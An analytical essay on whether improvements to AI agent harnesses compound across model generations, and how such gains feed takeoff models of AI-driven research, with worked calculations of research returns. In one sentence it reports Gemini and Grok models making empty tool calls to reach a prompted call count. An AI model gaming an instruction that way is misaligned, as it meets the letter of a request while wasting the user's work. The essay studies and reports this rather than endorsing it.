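McAteer describes the cycle as "train -> absorb -> shed -> repeat". Builders train a model in a harness, delete the parts the model has absorbed and move on to whatever it can't yet do. He expects the process to end with a harness that mainly manages permissions and people's attention. His evidence is mostly launch announcements and interviews, which show that builders delete parts but not that the harness improved the next model.

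Harness gains would be a loan from the next model if that model would have gained the same abilities anyway, for example from more pretraining. A developer could test this by training the successor twice, once on transcripts from a plain harness and once on transcripts from an improved one. Tang and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. The model trained with better tools had almost no advantage in the plain harness. However, both models had learned the advice, and that improvement stayed in their weights.

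Chen and colleagues argue that gains would compound only if harness changes improve the substance of the transcripts, the model learns the improvement instead of relying on the harness, and the stronger model makes new harness changes worthwhile. If any of these conditions fails, they expect diminishing returns. Tang and colleagues' results give some support to the last condition. Tools designed during training led to scores about three points higher on average than tools designed beforehand for the untrained model. In the second half of training, for example, the model had begun to run fewer tests, and the tool that prepared its final patch was changed to run them automatically. The resulting tools worked almost as well for a fresh copy of the model that trained with them from the beginning. But two passes through the training tasks are too few to show whether later rounds would keep producing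 similar gains.

Harnesses tuned for one model have had mixed results with newer ones. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a post about Simple Strands Agent, reports that many prompts, tools and workflows tuned for one model helped less with a newer version or even hurt, and calls such gains "brittle and noncompounding". The post gives no figures for this claim, but CORE-Agent is a measured example, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points lower in it than in Claude Code. In contrast, the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench helped a newer Claude model more than it helped the model used in the search.

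Changes that remove ambiguity seem more likely to last than changes that correct a model's habits. Suppose an agent asks the harness to replace a line of code that occurs in three places. A poor editing tool replaces all three, while a better one requires more surrounding text to identify the right line, then lists exactly what changed. Any model would benefit from the better tool. By contrast, telling Claude models to make more than 50 tool calls got them to interrupt long stretches of reasoning to check facts, but Gemini and Grok models took the number literally and made empty calls to reach it.

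Training may also make some harness choices hard to change. According to the post, GPT models edit files best with a particular patch format because of their training. A new harness for such a model has to keep that format, even if a better one exists. This dependence appears limited among the strongest models, though, because their makers' own coding harnesses had no consistent advantage in HarnessOpt-Bench or in Arjmandi's study.

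On this evidence, the loan reading fits written guidance and rules that compensate for bad habits. The second reading fits tools better, because a model can learn to use tools more effectively and still need them. It is unclear whether new harness work keeps adding as much with each generation. In AISI's comparison of simple and elaborate harnesses, the gap was narrowing by late 2025, but on ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra at least as much as it helped its predecessor.

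### Dividing the credit for a jump

Many engineers noticed that coding agents became much more useful around Christmas 2025. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer, discussed the change on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*. According to McAteer's quotation, he said that the harness had changed, post-training had changed a little and new pretrained models had arrived. He called it "a big jump which is not that easy to pin down what did it". The notes for the episode, *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, describe him as an enthusiastic daily user of Codex. He offered no measurement of the jump, so his remark is an informed user's impression.

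Separating model gains from harness gains is difficult partly because companies release model and harness updates close together and usually publish one score for the combination. But even complete data might not give a unique answer. In Tang and colleagues' table, moving from the plain model in the plain harness to the trained pair adds 6.6 points. Counting the model change first attributes 0.9 points to the model and 5.7 to the harness, while counting the harness change first attributes 3.4 to the model and 3.2 to the harness. Averaging the two orders gives the model 2.1 and the harness 4.5, but that is a convention for dividing a joint gain, and the data don't support it over the other splits.

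Pretraining, post-training and the harness can be upgraded one at a time in six different orders, and a full test would need eight systems to cover every combination of old and new versions. Outsiders can swap the harness around a released model, but they rarely get a new pretrained model with the old post-training. Post-training also depends on the harness that produced its transcripts, so even a developer would have to decide whether to credit the harness or post-training for a skill the model learned during post-training.

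Test conditions can also change scores. When the Simple Strands Agent team removed the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2, accuracy typically rose by 5–10%, as large as many published harness gains. A company that reports a better score after upgrading its servers could easily credit the model or the harness mistakenly.

The available tests suggest that the model was the main cause of the winter jump. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, did as well in METR's plain loop as in Claude Code. The later Claude Opus 5 also did as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. But the agents ran unattended in both tests, so the tests would miss any help that newer harnesses gave engineers working alongside an agent.

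## Harness gains in models of an AI takeoff

AI takeoff forecasters usually treat the harness as one part of "software", along with training methods, model architectures and data. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves this software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether this would happen once AI could do all AI research. Research effort would keep growing, but improvements would also get harder to find.

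### The returns parameter r

Eth and Davidson use a toy model, which measures progress in research papers, to show when AI software progress speeds up and when it slows down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Suppose each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs three papers, which two researchers write in 1.5 months, and every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. All the doublings together take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so the model predicts infinite progress within eight months, though physical limits would slow it down first. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing.

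The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It is about 1.7 in the accelerating version of the toy model and 0.63 in the fizzling one. When AI does all the research, each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and with r = 0.7 it takes 35% longer. At r = 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. A fizzle can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

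Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives r from a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster the difficulty of finding improvements grows. A λ below 1 means doubling the number of researchers gives less than twice the progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The returns parameter is λ / β.

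### What the estimates of r include

Epoch AI's researchers estimated r for five kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with the amount of research behind them.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Computation needed for a given playing strength |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Solving optimisation problems |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Training compute |
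| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of training data |
| Logic-formula solvers | 3.5 | Solving problems |

Chess has by far the best data, because the developers of the Stockfish engine estimate how much strength each update adds and log every test they run. The chess estimate of r has a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so the true value could be above or below 1. The other four estimates each come from a single average growth rate, and none is significantly above 1. Estimates of r for the US economy as a whole are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

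None of these fields involves a harness around a language model. Chess research proceeds most like harness work, since developers propose patches to a program and check them with automated tests. But each chess patch improves a complete player, while a harness edit improves only the part of the agent outside the model.

Eth and Davidson include scaffolding in their definition of software, but the efficiency data behind their estimate of r mostly leave it out. Their main figure for language models, a doubling of training efficiency about every eight months, describes base models without any additions. They therefore raise r by up to 2× for methods that multiply the benefits of better training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, and by perhaps another 2× for new capabilities. Their resulting best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

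These adjustments are judgements, and the one for scaffolding is less well supported than it looks. Eth and Davidson support it with the 2023 estimates of compute-equivalent gains, which measure the value of techniques at one moment, but r depends on whether such gains continue. A harness that provides a one-time 5× gain raises the level of AI software without changing its later growth rate.

They then cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more and more compute for experiments, and a software-only explosion would happen without that growth. They would put r lower if progress requires large experiments, and higher if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains. The potential of harness work therefore helps determine whether their estimate is above or below 1.

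### Following one doubling around the loop

Suppose that a better harness doubles effective research input once, so that AI researchers get through twice as much useful work on the same chips. Suppose also that r is 0.6 and that any gain in software raises research input by the same proportion. The harness's doubling leads to 0.6 doublings of software. These add 0.6 doublings of research input, which lead to another 0.36 doublings of software, and so on. The total rise in research input is

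1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 doublings,

or about 5.7-fold. The harness supplied one of those doublings, and the research it made possible supplied the other 1.5. The benefit then stops growing. Software still improves after that, more and more slowly, as it would have done without the harness, but research input stays about 5.7 times higher than it would otherwise have been.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on r:

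| r | Total doublings | Rise in research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7-fold |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 59-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Small errors in r matter enormously near 1. The interval for chess alone covers everything from a 4.5-fold rise to one without limit.

With r = 1.2, the terms are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. But with r above 1, the loop would accelerate without the new harness too, so the harness mainly brings the acceleration forward. If the AI researchers in the toy model worked twice as fast from the start, every doubling would take half as long and the eight months would become four. A one-time harness gain can thus be amplified several times over when r is below 1, or bring an explosion forward when r is above 1, even if harness gains themselves don't compound.

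The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, so there are no human bottlenecks. It also assumes that r stays constant, though r must eventually fall to zero as software nears its physical limits, and that new software is available at once, although training a new model can take months. Finally, it assumes that the harness doubles useful research output, which is much harder than doubling a benchmark score.

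The most doubtful assumption is that researchers never run short of compute for experiments. If doubling AI labour instead raises research input by only a third of a doubling, because the rest depends on experiments that need chips, each round of the feedback loop is a third as strong. With r = 1.2, the ratio between terms falls to 0.4, the doublings sum to 1.67, and AI labour rises 3.2-fold and then stops growing. Better software could offset some of this by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Epoch AI warns that its simple model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments are very important and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need.

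### Counting the same gain twice

If better models improve AI software threefold a year and better harnesses improve it twofold, but each new model absorbs everything the previous harness supplied, the best available system improves only threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years. A forecaster who multiplied the two rates would predict sixfold a year, or 216-fold over three years.

Counting a harness gain twice also inflates r, the return to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is ln(3) / ln(3) = 1. Adding a twofold harness gain that the new models have already absorbed counts that gain twice and raises r to ln(6) / ln(3) = 1.63. Because r is now above 1, the forecast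 predicts an explosion.

To avoid counting harness gains twice, a forecaster needs to know what a growth estimate covers. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold progress a year for pretraining alone and two, of 3.5-fold and tenfold, for the "entire stack" of methods. Adding harness gains to the pretraining figure may be reasonable, but an entire-stack figure probably already includes many of them.

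A real but one-time gain can also inflate estimates of the return to research. Suppose that software improves threefold a year for three years and that developers also adopt a harness worth 5×. The total improvement is 135-fold, and the return to research appears to be ln(135) / ln(27), or 1.49. Once the harness stops improving, the return goes back to 1. Much of the growth in agents' abilities since 2023 came while developers were giving models their first good tools, so estimates from this period could be considerably inflated in this way.

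### Why harness work might loop quickly or stall

Harness work could be the fastest part of the loop because it avoids training. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds of edits in two weeks, while pretraining a leading model can occupy a large data centre for months. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers short of compute could turn to scaffolding, prompting and brief fine-tuning, which could also keep progress going between training runs.

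Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where researchers can check results quickly and with few resources. Their examples include running models more efficiently and elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model. Much harness work is elicitation. They expect AI to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to verify.

But speeding up only one part of the work can produce what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose that a system's compute cost has two parts that add up, so that its overall efficiency A is given by

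1 / A = 1 / A₁ + 1 / A₂,

and AI improves only A₂. If both parts start at 2, overall efficiency is 1. Doubling A₂ raises it to 1.33, and a tenfold improvement raises it to 1.82. However good A₂ becomes, overall efficiency never passes 2. Progress then waits until AI can also improve the other part. If A₂ stands for harness work and A₁ for training, this gives a rapid rise in capability that stops at the limits of the model.

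A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving has a low ceiling, as with the kernel that AlphaEvolve made faster.

Testing harness edits also gets more expensive as the gains shrink, because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gain. If a three-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 costs about $85,000 to detect, as Lehmann and Vahdati calculated, a gain of 1.5 points would cost about $340,000. Harness work avoids the cost of training but still needs compute for testing, so AI researchers who propose twice as many edits don't help much without the money or compute to tell real gains from lucky results.

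In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping with an apple harvest. They are responding to a common complaint that autonomous agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If the complaint is right, a team that uses agents to improve its harness should expect a burst of easy gains, then little more until a better AI model arrives.

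Early evidence from the training side fits this picture. METR asked six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000 each, to speed up a heavily optimised program for training a small language model. People had already made the program 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of work. The agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Such a polished program leaves few easy gains, so this result is weak evidence of how agents would do on a harness that nobody has tuned.

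### Measuring the whole loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The self-sustaining condition is

return to research × research gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 comes from data on past models and means one more ECI point takes about 15% more effective training compute. If the return to research is 1, finding a 15% software improvement takes 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model one point better makes researchers at least 15% more productive.

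They roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point over 16 points. At that rate, each doubling of software leads to 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59 of another, almost the same ratio as in the worked example, so the extra research would amplify a one-time gain but not sustain an explosion.

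The 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point. But the threshold may also be too high, because it assumes a return to research of 1, based on threefold annual progress in pretraining. With the tenfold figure for the entire stack, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below their estimate of the actual gain. Including post-training and harness progress can therefore move the estimated gain from below the threshold to above it.

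Research effort has probably been growing faster than the threefold a year the paper assumed, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a July note from METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on the pace of research the most uncertain link.

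The calculation credits the entire rise in productivity to the 16-point rise in the ECI, so it counts harness gains as model gains. Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rise in productivity covers exactly the period in which staff gained a coding harness and learned to use it. If the harness and new working habits accounted for a twofold gain, better models would account for the remaining twofold gain, or about 4% per ECI point.

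Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, has the same limitation. The company used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI works under close human direction, and at AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

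The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose its shares correspond to shares of working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the overall speed, the roughly 64% at AL3 would also have to go 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress, which is compatible with the rise in the index. Human code review has become the bottleneck at the company as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

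The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the loop has taken off. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he interprets models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Those results come from a model and harness together, so a flat trend would suggest that neither is adding much there. It would not rule out faster work on easier tasks, such as routine coding, where most of the reported productivity gains are.

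The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates coding from the rest of research in its takeoff model. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but the number also depends on compute, and how much researchers learn from each one depends on their judgement. A large coding speed-up can therefore lead to a much smaller speed-up in AI progress. This is a sensible way to treat gains from coding harnesses, though the takeoff model's measure of coding uplift combines the effects of the harness and the AI model inside it.

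Separating the gains from models and harnesses would require an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. If the trial assigned teams an old or new model in an old or new harness, it would also show how much of the gain comes from each and whether the gains overlap. HarnessOpt-Bench swapped models and harnesses in a similar way, but it measured only how well the resulting agents improved other agents' harnesses. Outside evaluators might be able to run such a trial, because Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give them access to internal systems and data comparable to its own staff's.
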